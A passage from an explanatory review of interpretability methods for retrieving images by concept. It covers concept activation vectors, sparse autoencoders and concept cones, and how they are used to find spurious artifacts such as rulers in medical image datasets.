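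Step 3 produces a vector whether or not the layer represents the concept. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images has a CAV. With 60 training images and 4,096 neurons, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however the images are labelled. The user should therefore keep some labelled images out of the training and check that the score ranks those correctly. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples. They reject it if their test for the concept's effect on the model gives inconsistent results.

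### The examples define the concept

A CAV represents whatever distinguishes the two groups of images, which may not be the concept the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues trained one on photographs from ImageNet's "CEO" category and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the photographs wore suits. They also sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Three pictures are not much evidence, but Kim and colleagues suggest using such sorting to find biases in the example images.

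Concepts that often appear together are particularly hard to separate. Fong and Vedaldi trained weight vectors for different concepts and found that the vector for "bedroom" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the one for "headboard" and 0.85 with the one for "bed". A search for headboards in that layer would probably return bedrooms whether or not the headboard was visible.

Better counterexamples can improve the search. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs, which use related concepts as counterexamples instead of random things, such as dotted and meshed textures for a CAV of stripes. For headboards, the counterexamples could be bedrooms without headboards. If most of the ruler photographs show malignant moles, the counterexamples should include plenty of malignant moles without rulers, or the search may return malignant moles instead of rulers.

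### Two directions for the same concept

A simpler way to get a direction from labelled images is to subtract the average activation vector of the images without the concept from the average of those with it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this a Pattern-CAV and define it as the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the difference between the two averages, up to a constant factor.

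It may seem that this should be about the same as the classifier's weights, but it can be very different. Suppose one neuron responds to thin dark lines, which include both the marks on a ruler and hairs, and another neuron responds only to hairs. If t is the amount of ruler in a photograph and d is the amount of hair, the activations are

a₁ = t + d and a₂ = d.

Hair is a distractor here, meaning it affects the activations but is unrelated to the concept. Four photographs are enough to compare the two directions.

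| Photograph | t | d | a₁ | a₂ | Score with weights (1, −1) | Score with pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ruler, no hair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B: ruler, hair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **1** | **3** |
| C: no ruler, no hair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: no ruler, hair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **2** |

The average activation vector is (2, 1) for photographs with a ruler and (1, 1) for those without, so the Pattern-CAV, their difference, is (1, 0), which is exactly how a ruler changes the activations. But its score is a₁ = t + d, which includes the full effect of the hair, so photograph D ranks above photograph A. The AUROC is 0.75.

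A classifier can do better by giving the hair neuron a negative weight, even though that neuron does not respond to rulers. With weights (1, −1), the score is (t + d) − d = t, so the hair cancels out and the AUROC is 1.

The classifier's weights are therefore better for ranking, but they poorly describe what a ruler does to the activations. Subtracting the pattern (1, 0) from photograph B gives (2, 2), which matches photograph D, the same picture without its ruler. Subtracting the weights (1, −1) gives (2, 3), which no photograph can produce, because a₁ can't be less than a₂. The pattern is the better choice for removing a concept from a network's activations.

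Real neurons won't measure a distractor this cleanly. If the hair neuron has its own noise, with the same variance as the hair, the best weight for it is −0.5 instead of −1. The unwanted variation in the score is then half as large as with the pattern, so subtracting still helps, but much less than it would without the noise.

The classifier also has an advantage when neurons have arbitrary scales. If a neuron's activation is multiplied by c, a classifier trained without a penalty on its weights can divide that neuron's weight by c, which leaves the scores unchanged. With the pattern, the neuron's activation and its entry are both multiplied by c, so its contribution to the score grows by a factor of c². An SVM penalises large weights, so its scores aren't completely independent of scale, and putting the neurons on a common scale first is still sensible.

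The classifier's disadvantage is that it has to learn what to subtract, so with few examples it may subtract something that differed between the two groups only by chance. *Navigating Neural Space* notes that classifier-based CAVs depend on the random seed and the strength of the penalty, particularly when there is little data. The difference of averages has no settings to choose, so it may well give a better ranking with only a handful of labelled images.

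### Comparing the rankings in practice

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues compared the two directions in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 classifiers. They used concepts that they could add to or remove from an image, including a timestamp on skin photographs, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and the parts of cartoon-like birds. This gave them pairs of images that differed only in the concept, so they could measure how it changed the activations. The Pattern-CAV was closer to the direction of this change in every layer, while the SVM's weights better separated images with and without the concept, as measured by AUROC, which is the same trade-off as in the example with hair. These concepts were artificial, though, so the difference could be much larger or smaller for real rulers.

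*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* recommends SVM weights for retrieval for this reason. It tests them on medical images against the best single neuron, which the researchers also chose using labelled images. The next table gives the results for the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each relevant image's position in the ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

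| Concept | AUROC, best neuron | AUROC, CAV | Average precision, best neuron | Average precision, CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid (skin photograph) | 0.94 | **1.00** | 0.29 | **1.00** |
| Ruler (skin photograph) | 0.97 | **1.00** | 0.68 | **0.93** |
| Black circle (skin photograph) | 0.98 | 0.98 | **0.88** | 0.86 |
| Timestamp (endoscopy image) | 0.94 | **0.98** | 0.52 | **0.74** |
| Pacemaker (chest X-ray) | 0.91 | **0.98** | 0.52 | **0.87** |
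| Extra brightness (chest X-ray) | 0.82 | **1.00** | 0.12 | **1.00** |

The band-aid neuron has a high AUROC, but most of the images near the top of its ranking probably don't contain a band-aid. The CAV ranks the images almost perfectly. The gap in average precision between a single neuron and the CAV is even larger for extra brightness, perhaps because brightness affects many neurons a little.

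Across nine layers of three networks, the CAV had higher average precision than the best single neuron in 50 of the 54 comparisons. The clearest exceptions were pacemakers in the last block of ResNet50, where the best neuron scored 0.95 and the CAV 0.77, and timestamps in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, where the best neuron scored 0.83 and the CAV 0.43. A CAV could match any single neuron by giving it all the weight, so in these cases the training failed to find a direction as good as the neuron's. You can easily try both on the held-out images and keep the better one.

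The choice of layer also mattered. The CAV for pacemakers had an average precision of 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer of VGG16 and 0.87 in the tenth.

The user can also start with a few examples and improve the CAV in rounds. Pahde and colleagues suggest looking through the highest-scoring images that don't have the concept's label, correcting any wrong labels and retraining the CAV. Some of the medical audits that use the concept score start this way, with a small group of suspicious images.

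### Ranking by relevance

A neuron can be very active without affecting the network's answer. Suppose a later neuron subtracts a hair neuron's activation from a ruler neuron's activation, outputs the result or zero if the result is negative, and adds its output to the melanoma score. In one photograph the ruler neuron has an activation of 8 and the hair neuron 10, so the later neuron outputs zero and the ruler neuron adds nothing to the score. In another photograph, which shows no hair, the ruler neuron has an activation of 5 and the hair neuron 0, so the ruler neuron adds 5.

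Relevance is an estimate of how much a neuron contributed to the network's score for a label. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with that score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons at each layer according to how much each one contributed.

Pahde and colleagues describe two ways to pick the images that best represent a neuron. Activation maximisation (ActMax) picks the images where the neuron is most active, and relevance maximisation (RelMax) picks the images where it is most relevant to a chosen label. In the example, ActMax would rank the first photograph higher, and RelMax would rank the second higher.

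*Navigating Neural Space* uses RelMax to examine the neurons with the largest entries in two CAVs for a timestamp. The neurons from the Pattern-CAV focused on the timestamp, while some of those from the SVM-based CAV focused on unrelated features. The SVM may use some neurons to subtract distractors, like the hair neuron with its weight of −1. A large weight in a classifier-based CAV therefore doesn't show that a neuron responds to the concept.

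A search for a concept can also use relevance instead of activation. The user computes every neuron's relevance to one label, trains a new direction on these relevances, and ranks images by the projection onto it. Because relevance depends on the label, this score can distinguish a concept's legitimate use in one diagnosis from its spurious use in another. Pahde and colleagues propose the score but use activations in their retrieval tests, so their results don't show whether it ranks images better.

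Ranking by activation is better for finding every photograph with a ruler, because a ruler that didn't affect the diagnosis would have little relevance, and ranking by relevance could put its photograph near the bottom. Relevance is more useful for finding photographs where the ruler may have affected the diagnosis, to the extent that the relevance estimate is accurate.

### Searching without counterexamples

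*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (Gu and Tresp, 2020) builds a direction from positive examples alone. The method replaces each activation with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, scales each image's vector to length 1, adds the vectors, and scales the sum to length 1. The result, called a "semantic vector", has the highest total cosine similarity to the example vectors of any vector of length 1. Its entry for a neuron roughly reflects how often that neuron is active when the concept is present. The search ranks images by the cosine similarity between their ordinary activations and the semantic vector.

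The weakness is that a neuron active for almost every image gets a large entry for every concept. A classifier trained with counterexamples would learn to give that neuron little weight.

The method still seems to work for many concepts. Gu and Tresp computed semantic vectors in a late layer of VGG16 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours. The top images they show contain the right objects, textures and materials, but not the right colours. They argue that late layers don't need colour, since VGG16 classified grey versions of the photographs nearly as well as the originals, and fully recovered its accuracy after retraining. Fong and Vedaldi also found that later layers generally represent concepts better, with colours an exception.

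### Similarity for a chosen purpose

It is also possible to combine a query image with learned weights, so that the search finds images similar to the query in the ways that matter for one particular response. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, did this to study brain cells in macaques that respond mostly to bodies but also to some objects. For each recording site, they trained weights w that predict the cells' response to pictures of a monkey from the activations of ResNet50. Their similarity between images x and y is

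s(x, y) = cos(w ⊙ a(x), w ⊙ a(y)),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Given an object that strongly activated the cells, they searched for the most similar picture of the monkey. Long, thin parts of objects, for example, matched the monkey's arms and shoulders.

This partly solves the problem of how to weight neurons by importance, which Bäuerle and colleagues left open. Once the user chooses a single response to predict, each neuron has just one weight.

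But weighted similarity can't subtract a distractor. Each neuron's weight appears in both vectors, so their dot product squares it, and a negative weight acts like a positive one. With the weights (1, −1) and photograph B as the query, the similarity is 0.98 for photograph D, which has hair but no ruler, and 0.83 for photograph A, which has a ruler but no hair. Both are the same as without weights. The method works best when most weights are close to zero, because it then ignores most of the irrelevant neurons. Lappe and colleagues encouraged such weights during training.

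### A search tool for personal concepts

In July 2022, Google released Mood Board Search, a tool for searching with CAVs. *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors* (Kim and Lentz, 2022) describes how a user drags in a few images that convey an idea such as "peaceful". The user can give some images more weight, or add images that show the opposite of the idea. The tool turns these images into a CAV, using a network such as GoogLeNet or MobileNet, and searches a collection for the closest matches. It divides every image in the collection in 15 ways, so it can also find a match in one part of an image.

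The tool works best when the user's images have similar colours, patterns, textures or compositions. Kim and Lentz developed it with artists and photographers, who were often inspired when the model's version of a concept differed from their own. An auditor looking for rulers would count those mismatches as errors.

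## How can the concepts in an image be separated without labels?

Someone who searches with a picture of an astronaut at sunset will get other astronauts, other sunsets and perhaps some cartoons about space travel, all in one ranked list. Each result shares something with the query, but not always the same thing. A concept activation vector could pick out the astronauts, but only if the user already had astronauts in mind and had collected examples of them. Several recent methods try to find the concepts from the activations alone, though some still need labels of a kind, which they get from another network.

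### Splitting the neighbours into two groups

The method in *Concept Retrieval* takes one query image and returns several sets of images, ideally one for each concept in the query. It uses embeddings from a CLIP-style encoder and begins with an ordinary search for every image whose cosine similarity to the query is above a threshold. The threshold is deliberately low because two images that share only a sunset may have fairly dissimilar embeddings.

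The next step is to look for one concept among these neighbours. Suppose one neighbour shows an astronaut training in a swimming pool. It is close to the other astronauts and far from the sunsets, so a histogram of its similarities to the other neighbours has two humps. Another neighbour, which shows an astronaut on a beach at dusk, is fairly close to both groups, so the two humps in its histogram merge.

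The method fits a mixture of two Gaussians, or bell curves, to each neighbour's histogram. If the curve for the closer images has average μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the other has μ₂ and σ₂, the separation score is

(μ₁ − σ₁) − (μ₂ + σ₂).

With invented numbers, the pool photograph might have averages of 0.80 and 0.50 and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06, giving a score of 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20. The beach photograph might have averages of 0.70 and 0.62 and standard deviations of 0.05 for both groups, giving a score of 0.65 − 0.67 = −0.02. The neighbour with the highest score becomes the "surrogate" for a concept. Both its groups must contain enough images, and the query must be in the closer group, because otherwise the query would lack the concept.

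The fitted curves also determine which images belong to the concept. The method keeps the images whose probability of belonging to the closer group is above a cut-off. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.68 is three standard deviations from both averages. If the closer group makes up 30% of the pool photograph's neighbours, that image has a 0.39 probability of belonging to it.

It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the embeddings of these images. PCA finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The method keeps the smallest number of directions that together account for at least 25% of the variance. If these directions are the columns of a matrix W and e is the query's embedding, written as a row, then

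e_c = e W Wᵀ

is the projection of the query onto them. The images with the highest cosine similarity to e_c are the results for the first concept.

To find a second concept, the method changes the 10% of embeddings in the dataset that best match the first concept's average. It subtracts from each one its projection onto the same directions, then looks for a new surrogate. Most embeddings are unchanged, so an astronaut can still appear in a later set, such as one of cartoons. Extracting three concepts takes 4.29 seconds per query on one processor.

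For a picture of an astronaut, the researchers interpret five of the resulting sets as an astronaut with a planet in the background, a person with a backpack on a journey of exploration, a sunset, a heroic figure in an otherworldly atmosphere, and an astronaut cartoon. The method produces only images, so the researchers supplied these names themselves. The concepts depend as much on the dataset as on the query. When the researchers used a general picture of a person to search a collection of fashion photographs, the sets showed denim outerwear, striped tops and wide-leg grey bottoms.

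The PCA step is a little puzzling. PCA ordinarily subtracts the average embedding first, so the directions it finds are the ways in which the images differ. If every image in the group expressed "astronaut" equally strongly, "astronaut" would have no variance, and no direction would include it. In the researchers' example of dogs jumping for a frisbee, the first three directions correspond to the height of the jump, the breed, and the distance from the camera. Projecting the query onto such directions would keep these details but could lose the concept the images share. Without the subtraction, the first direction would mostly follow the average, which is what the images have in common, and the step would make more sense.

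### Are the sets really separate, and really varied?

The researchers compare their method with two simpler ones on LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of attractive pictures from the web. Plain retrieval takes the 60 nearest images and divides them into three sets. K-means clustering assigns each image to the closest of three cluster centres.

| Measure | *Concept Retrieval* | K-means | Plain retrieval |
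|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.92 | 0.98 | **0.99** |
| Consistency | 0.87 | **0.88** | 0.83 |
| Diversity within a concept | **0.59** | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Diversity across concepts | **0.15** | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Relevance measures how similar a concept's embedding is to the query, compared with concepts from other images. The new method scores lowest, as expected, because it is designed to move away from the query's nearest neighbours.

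The clearest gain is in diversity across concepts, which is scored as (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between a concept and the most similar of the other concepts. The score of 0.15 means an average cosine similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.90 for k-means and 0.98 for plain retrieval, so the three sets are much less alike. Plain retrieval is a weak baseline here, though, because splitting one ranked list into three was unlikely to produce three different concepts.

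The gain in diversity within a concept is small, and the score may not measure diversity. The score is the share of the variance that lies in the leading principal components, so shrinking all the differences between images equally wouldn't change it. Twenty nearly identical photographs that differ only in brightness would score almost 1, because one component would explain nearly all of their small variance, while twenty that differ in many unrelated ways would score low.

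The consistency scores actually point the other way. Consistency is the length of the average of the retrieved embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, the total variance of a set is exactly 1 minus the square of its consistency. That gives roughly 0.24 for the new method, 0.23 for k-means and 0.31 for plain retrieval, so by this measure the plain neighbours are the most varied. (These figures are approximate because the table averages over many images.)

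The researchers also ran a study with 32 people and 21 sets of images, three for each of seven query images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Participants first saw a set without the query, and 95% recognised a concept that its images shared. They described the concept in one to four words, then saw the query and judged whether it contained that concept. In total, 79% said it did (62% fully and 17% partially), compared with 33% when a random image replaced the query and 41% for a comparison based on matching objects.

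The difference between 79% and 33% is good evidence that the sets are related to the query. The 33% also suggests that many of the names people chose were broad enough to fit an unrelated picture. The 95% is harder to interpret without a comparison, because people would probably also see a common concept in many sets of plain nearest neighbours. It also doesn't show that they all saw the same concept.

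On diversity across concepts, 90% of participants found the sets different, but only 67% found all three different from each other. Participants also judged the new method's sets more diverse than those from plain retrieval, by a margin of 14%. That judgment supports the claim about diversity within a concept better than the variance score does, although it rests on only seven queries.

Anyone repeating the work will also have to guess the size of the neighbourhood, because the paper gives two different thresholds. It is one standard deviation relative to the dataset's average in the description of the method, but a quarter of one in the section on parameters. If the similarities followed a bell curve and the threshold lay above the average, the first would admit about 16% of the dataset and the second about 40%. The researchers report that the method is stable over a broad range of settings,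 so the difference may not matter much.

They acknowledge that the user can't control which concepts come out, and that a concept may be too rare in the dataset to form a separate hump. Both limitations would be serious for someone looking for rulers in skin photographs. If only 100 of 10,000 photographs contained rulers, the method might return sets for pale skin, dark moles and hair but none for rulers, and the user would have no way to ask for one.

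### Sparse autoencoders

*Concept Retrieval* starts from scratch with each query. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns one large set of features from a whole dataset, and any later search can reuse them. An SAE is a small network that represents each activation vector as a combination of features, most of which are zero for any given image.

It has two parts. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the feature values z, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

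z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, so x̂ is b plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Nobody labels the images. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d),

where d is the number of features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values. An SAE usually has several times as many features as the vector has entries, so it could reproduce each vector in many ways. The penalty makes it prefer ways that use few features, in the hope that "astronaut" and "sunset" then get a feature each.

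Training also has to keep each column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every feature value tiny and every column very long, without making the features any sparser. The fixed length also gives the features a common scale, which the units of an ordinary hidden layer don't have.

The penalty makes every feature value too low and erases faint concepts. Suppose the right value for a feature is 5 and λ is 1. The SAE minimises (5 − z)² + z, which gives z = 4.5. If the right value is 0.4, the result is zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values, but k is then the same for every image, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

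Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid choosing a single k. During training, their SAE reconstructs each embedding many times, first from its 64 largest feature values, then from roughly twice as many each time, up to all 6,144. The objective is a weighted sum of the errors:

α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

The largest features have to give a decent reconstruction by themselves, so they tend to represent broad concepts, while the smaller ones add detail. This is a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. After training, the SAE can use as many features as an image needs.

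The version that Zaigrajew and colleagues use for search left only 0.7% of the variance in CLIP's 768-entry embeddings unexplained, compared with 17% for a TopK SAE trained with k = 64. But it isn't very sparse. About 83% of its features are zero for a typical ImageNet photograph, and the remaining features, roughly 1,050, still outnumber the entries in the embedding. Most of their values are probably small. The researchers attribute low values to the need to reconstruct the embedding and don't treat them as meaningful.

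The features have no names after training. CLIP embeds words and pictures in the same space, so Zaigrajew and colleagues named features by comparing each one's direction with the embeddings of common words from image captions. They accepted a name if the cosine similarity was above 0.42, the best word scored at least twice as high as the second best, and no other feature matched the word better. Only 140 of the 6,144 features passed, about 2%. Their names include "smile", "heart", "germany" and "trio" (for pictures of three people or things).

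The other 98% may still be meaningful. The word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue would fail the test because its best word couldn't score twice as high as its second best. But some features do seem of little use to a person. One that matched the strings "hl", "hri" and "hig" responded to captions with words that begin with h.

### Explaining a match and shifting it

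An ordinary search gives a similarity score without explaining it. With an SAE, the user can look up which features have high values for both the query and the result. In an example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of a picture of an Irish police vehicle showed another Irish police vehicle and a British one. They list the eight strongest features for each picture, and the overlap between the lists plausibly explains why the pictures matched.

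They also searched on the feature values themselves, using the sum of absolute differences as the distance. The first result stayed the same, and the second was the same type of vehicle from a different angle. This is only one query, so it can't show that either kind of search is better.

The more interesting possibility is to change a feature and search again. They raised the value of the "germany" feature for the Irish vehicle from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30, decoded the result back into an embedding, and searched with that. The original image remained the closest match, at a growing distance, and the second result became a German police vehicle. (Their text says that it replaced an Irish vehicle and their caption says a British one.)

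The algebra shows what such an edit does. The decoder is linear, so raising a feature from 0.3 to 20 adds 19.7 times its direction d to the decoded query. For any candidate image y,

(x̂ + 19.7d) · y = x̂ · y + 19.7(d · y).

The first term is the candidate's ordinary similarity to the query, and d · y is its concept score for "germany". If the candidates all have about the same length, the edited search ranks them by a weighted sum of the two. A user could do the same with a concept activation vector, but with the SAE nobody had to collect pictures of German things.

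These edits were very large. The researchers scaled the embeddings to an average length of about 27.7, so adding 19.7d changes the query by roughly 70% of that length, and a value of 30 adds more than the whole length. In the ImageNet validation photographs, their SAE produced a value above 15 only 21 times. The edited query is therefore well outside the range of real images, and a user would have to find by trial and error how much to add before the results no longer match the police vehicle. Zaigrajew and colleagues give examples of these searches but no retrieval scores.

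### Keeping the kind of dog

Another weakness of a single direction for "animal" is that it only measures how much animal an image contains. If the query shows a dog in a park, the user may want other dogs, not just other animals. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, give each concept a group of directions. They approximate an embedding as a sum of parts, one for each concept in the image. Each part is a weighted sum of that concept's directions, with no negative weights. All such sums for a concept form a cone.

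To search for one concept, the user replaces the query with the closest vector in that concept's cone and ranks the images by cosine similarity to that vector. In an invented example, the embeddings have three entries, for dog, cat and park. The query, a dog in a park, is (1, 0, 2). The animal cone consists of all combinations of the dog and cat directions, so the closest vector in it is (1, 0, 0).

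| Photograph | Embedding | Similarity to whole query | Score on one "animal" direction (1, 1, 0) | Similarity to animal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty park | (0, 0, 1) | **0.89** | 0 | 0 |
| Cat in a park | (0, 1, 2) | 0.80 | **1** | 0 |
| Dog indoors | (1, 0, 0) | 0.45 | **1** | **1** |
| Cat indoors | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | **1** | 0 |

The ordinary search ranks an empty park above a dog. The single direction removes the park but doesn't separate dogs from cats, whereas the cone does both.

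The main version of SLiCC fits its directions to images with broad labels such as "animal", without using the narrower labels such as "dog". A second version needs only the names of the concepts. It uses CLIP to compare each image with a phrase like "This is a picture of an animal" and treats the best-matching concepts as labels. Li and colleagues measured both versions by the average precision of the first 20 results. The next table gives the scores for the largest of their three CLIP encoders, with the cones learned by an autoencoder.

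| Dataset | Broad label: whole query | Broad: human labels | Broad: CLIP labels | Narrow label: whole query | Narrow: human labels | Narrow: CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.794 | **0.975** | 0.891 | 0.694 | **0.810** | 0.689 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.851 | **0.987** | 0.927 | 0.784 | **0.885** | 0.810 |
| MIRFlickr | 0.714 | **0.958** | 0.892 | 0.680 | **0.845** | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100 collages | 0.601 | **0.950** | 0.748 | 0.450 | **0.758** | 0.460 |

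With human labels, filtering improved every score, including those for the narrow labels. This is strong evidence that the cones keep distinctions they weren't trained to make, although Li and colleagues used narrow labels on a validation set to choose the number of directions.

When the labels came from CLIP instead of humans, filtering still helped to find images with the same broad concept. For narrow concepts, such as dogs, it did about as well as an unfiltered search on COCO and the collages. This version also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. On pairs of handwritten digits, with a smaller CLIP encoder, it scored between 0.24 and 0.43, while an unfiltered search scored 0.69.

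Li and colleagues also tested SpLiCE, which rewrites an image's embedding as a combination of word embeddings and needs no labels. They sorted the words by concept and kept only the relevant ones. On COCO, this scored 0.681 for broad labels and 0.564 for narrow ones, worse than not filtering.

Restricting the amounts to positive numbers was important. Allowing negative amounts lowered the COCO score for narrow labels from 0.810 to 0.664. Separating the concepts more completely was less clearly useful. The simpler way to get a query's animal part uses only the animal cone, so the part can include things that animals share with other concepts. Fitting all the concepts in the image at once removes more of this overlap. In the version without an autoencoder, this lowered the score for narrow labels on COCO from 0.785 to 0.739 and raised it on the collages from 0.658 to 0.721. Perhaps the results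 differ because the collages combine objects at random, whereas in ordinary photographs the surroundings help identify the animal.

A third version of SLiCC needs neither labels nor concept names. It learns groups of features and, for each image, keeps only the few groups with the largest values. Li and colleagues show example searches but no scores, so it is unclear how well cones work when the concepts aren't given.

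### Finding the features for a named concept

An SAE can have thousands of unnamed features, which makes it hard to find the ones for a particular concept. Matching directions to words works only for encoders like CLIP, and even there it named few features. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) starts from the concept and searches for the features. The network is SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, and the SAE has 5,120 features for each position in the image.

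1. SDXL-Turbo generates 25 images for each of 20 objects, such as bears and sandwiches.
2. SAM 3, a network that outlines whatever a text prompt names, marks where the object is in each image.
3. For each feature, the method computes its share of the total activation inside the object's outline, and subtracts its share inside the outlines of the other objects. It ranks the features by the difference.
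4. It trains a linear classifier to tell the positions inside the outline from those outside it, using only the top k features. A binary search finds the smallest k, up to 64, whose accuracy is at least 95% of what a classifier with all the features achieves.

The background of an image provides good counterexamples for an object in it, because both have the same style and lighting. No person labels anything, but the method depends on SAM 3 to recognise the object.

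Baker tests the chosen features by editing images with them. To remove bears, the edit suppresses the bear features while SDXL-Turbo generates the image. The score averages the share of bear images that a classifier no longer labels as bears and the share of other images that it still labels correctly. Making no edit would score about 0.5. The next table also gives the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to choose the features for each concept. The strength of the edit is set either by an automatic rule that takes little computation or by a compute-heavy search that generates and checks many images.

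| Method | Cost of choosing features | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | **27.8 trillion** | 0.833 | 0.911 |
| Adaptive thresholding | **27.8 trillion** | 0.830 | 0.845 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 27.9 trillion | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| SAeUron | 250 quadrillion | **0.850** | **0.960** |
| CASL | 56.3 quadrillion | 0.503 | 0.502 |

With the automatic strength, ESSI performs almost as well as SAeUron and uses about 9,000 times less compute. But two older methods, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing, perform practically as well as ESSI with practically the same compute. ESSI clearly outperforms them only with the searched strength, and that search takes another 30.6 quadrillion operations per concept, so ESSI then uses only about eight times less compute than SAeUron. CASL's poor result may be weak evidence of how well CASL works,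 since its developers built it for a different generator and tested it on faces.

With the automatic strength, ESSI removed the object from 68% of the images and left 99% of the others correctly labelled. In tests of adding an object to an image, it came third of the five methods with the automatic strength and first with the searched one. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between objects. With the searched strength, frogs, bears and waterfalls scored 1.00, while humans scored 0.51, almost the same as an unedited image. Baker points out that a network is not guaranteed to represent a given concept with a few features.

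A successful edit is better evidence about a feature than a high activation, because it shows that the feature affects the network's output. It doesn't show that the same features would rank images well, and Baker doesn't test retrieval. Someone looking for rulers could try ranking skin photographs with the classifier from the last step. But that classifier would only have learned to tell a ruler from the skin around it, so it might also score band-aids highly.

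## What can the search find in a dataset?

A collection of skin photographs may contain thousands of rulers, band-aids and ink marks that nobody has recorded. Searching for them with a concept activation vector (CAV) requires some labelled examples, while methods that need no labels may miss them entirely. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues combine the two approaches by grouping images without using labels to find a few suspicious ones, then using a CAV to find more like them.

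### From a few images to a labelled dataset

The procedure is a loop:

1. Take the images of one class, such as melanoma, and group them by how the network arrived at its answer. Pick a group whose images seem to share something suspicious, such as a ruler.
2. Label these images "ruler" and all the others "no ruler", and train a CAV on the labels.
3. Rank the images labelled "no ruler" by their concept score.
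4. Have a person look at the highest-scoring images and correct any wrong labels.
5. Retrain the CAV and go back to step 3, until the labels stop changing.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, and the first group has 15 that show rulers. A person checks 200 photographs per round and finds 60 more that show rulers in the first round, 20 in the second and none in the third. They have then labelled 95 photographs of rulers by looking at about 600 photographs.

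Some rulers may still be left. Step 2 treats every photograph with an unfound ruler as a counterexample, so training may push the CAV away from it. If the first 15 photographs all show white rulers, transparent ones may never reach the top of the ranking. The person could also check a random sample of the remaining 9,400 photographs. Finding no rulers in 300 of them gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contain one, but that could still be more than 90 photographs.

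Pahde and colleagues test the parts of this loop separately. They train the CAVs for the ranking on existing labels, so their scores don't show how good a CAV trained on 15 photographs would be or how many rounds it would take.

### Four medical datasets

The tests look for artifacts, which are features unrelated to the medical task that still correlate with the label. Some were already in the images. The researchers also inserted one artifact into each dataset, always in a single class.

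| Dataset | Contents | Task | Natural artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 skin photographs | Eight types of lesion | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert (part) | 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
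| PTB-XL | 21,837 electrical recordings of the heart | 23 conditions | None studied | Static noise in 50% of recordings with one condition |

For each image dataset, the researchers trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The networks came to rely heavily on the inserted artifacts. When the researchers added the black circle to every skin photograph in the test set, the share of non-melanoma lesions that ResNet50 classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

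The researchers know which images contain an artifact when they inserted it themselves, but for natural artifacts they depend on labels from earlier studies, and those labels are incomplete.

### Finding the first suspicious images

Grouping photographs by their activations would mostly sort them by what they show. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced, groups heatmaps instead. A heatmap shows the relevance of each pixel to the network's answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that had nothing to do with the sums.)

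In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a well-known example from the 2019 work, in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The photographs may look quite different, but their heatmaps all have high values in that corner.

SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps, computes the similarity of every pair and puts the results in a matrix W. In the simplest version of the next step, it computes the eigenvalues of

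L = D − W,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of W. If the heatmaps form groups that have no similarity to each other, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Real groups are rarely that separate, so the method looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. Suppose there are four horse photographs, two with a tag and two without, and the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after 0.4 suggests two groups.

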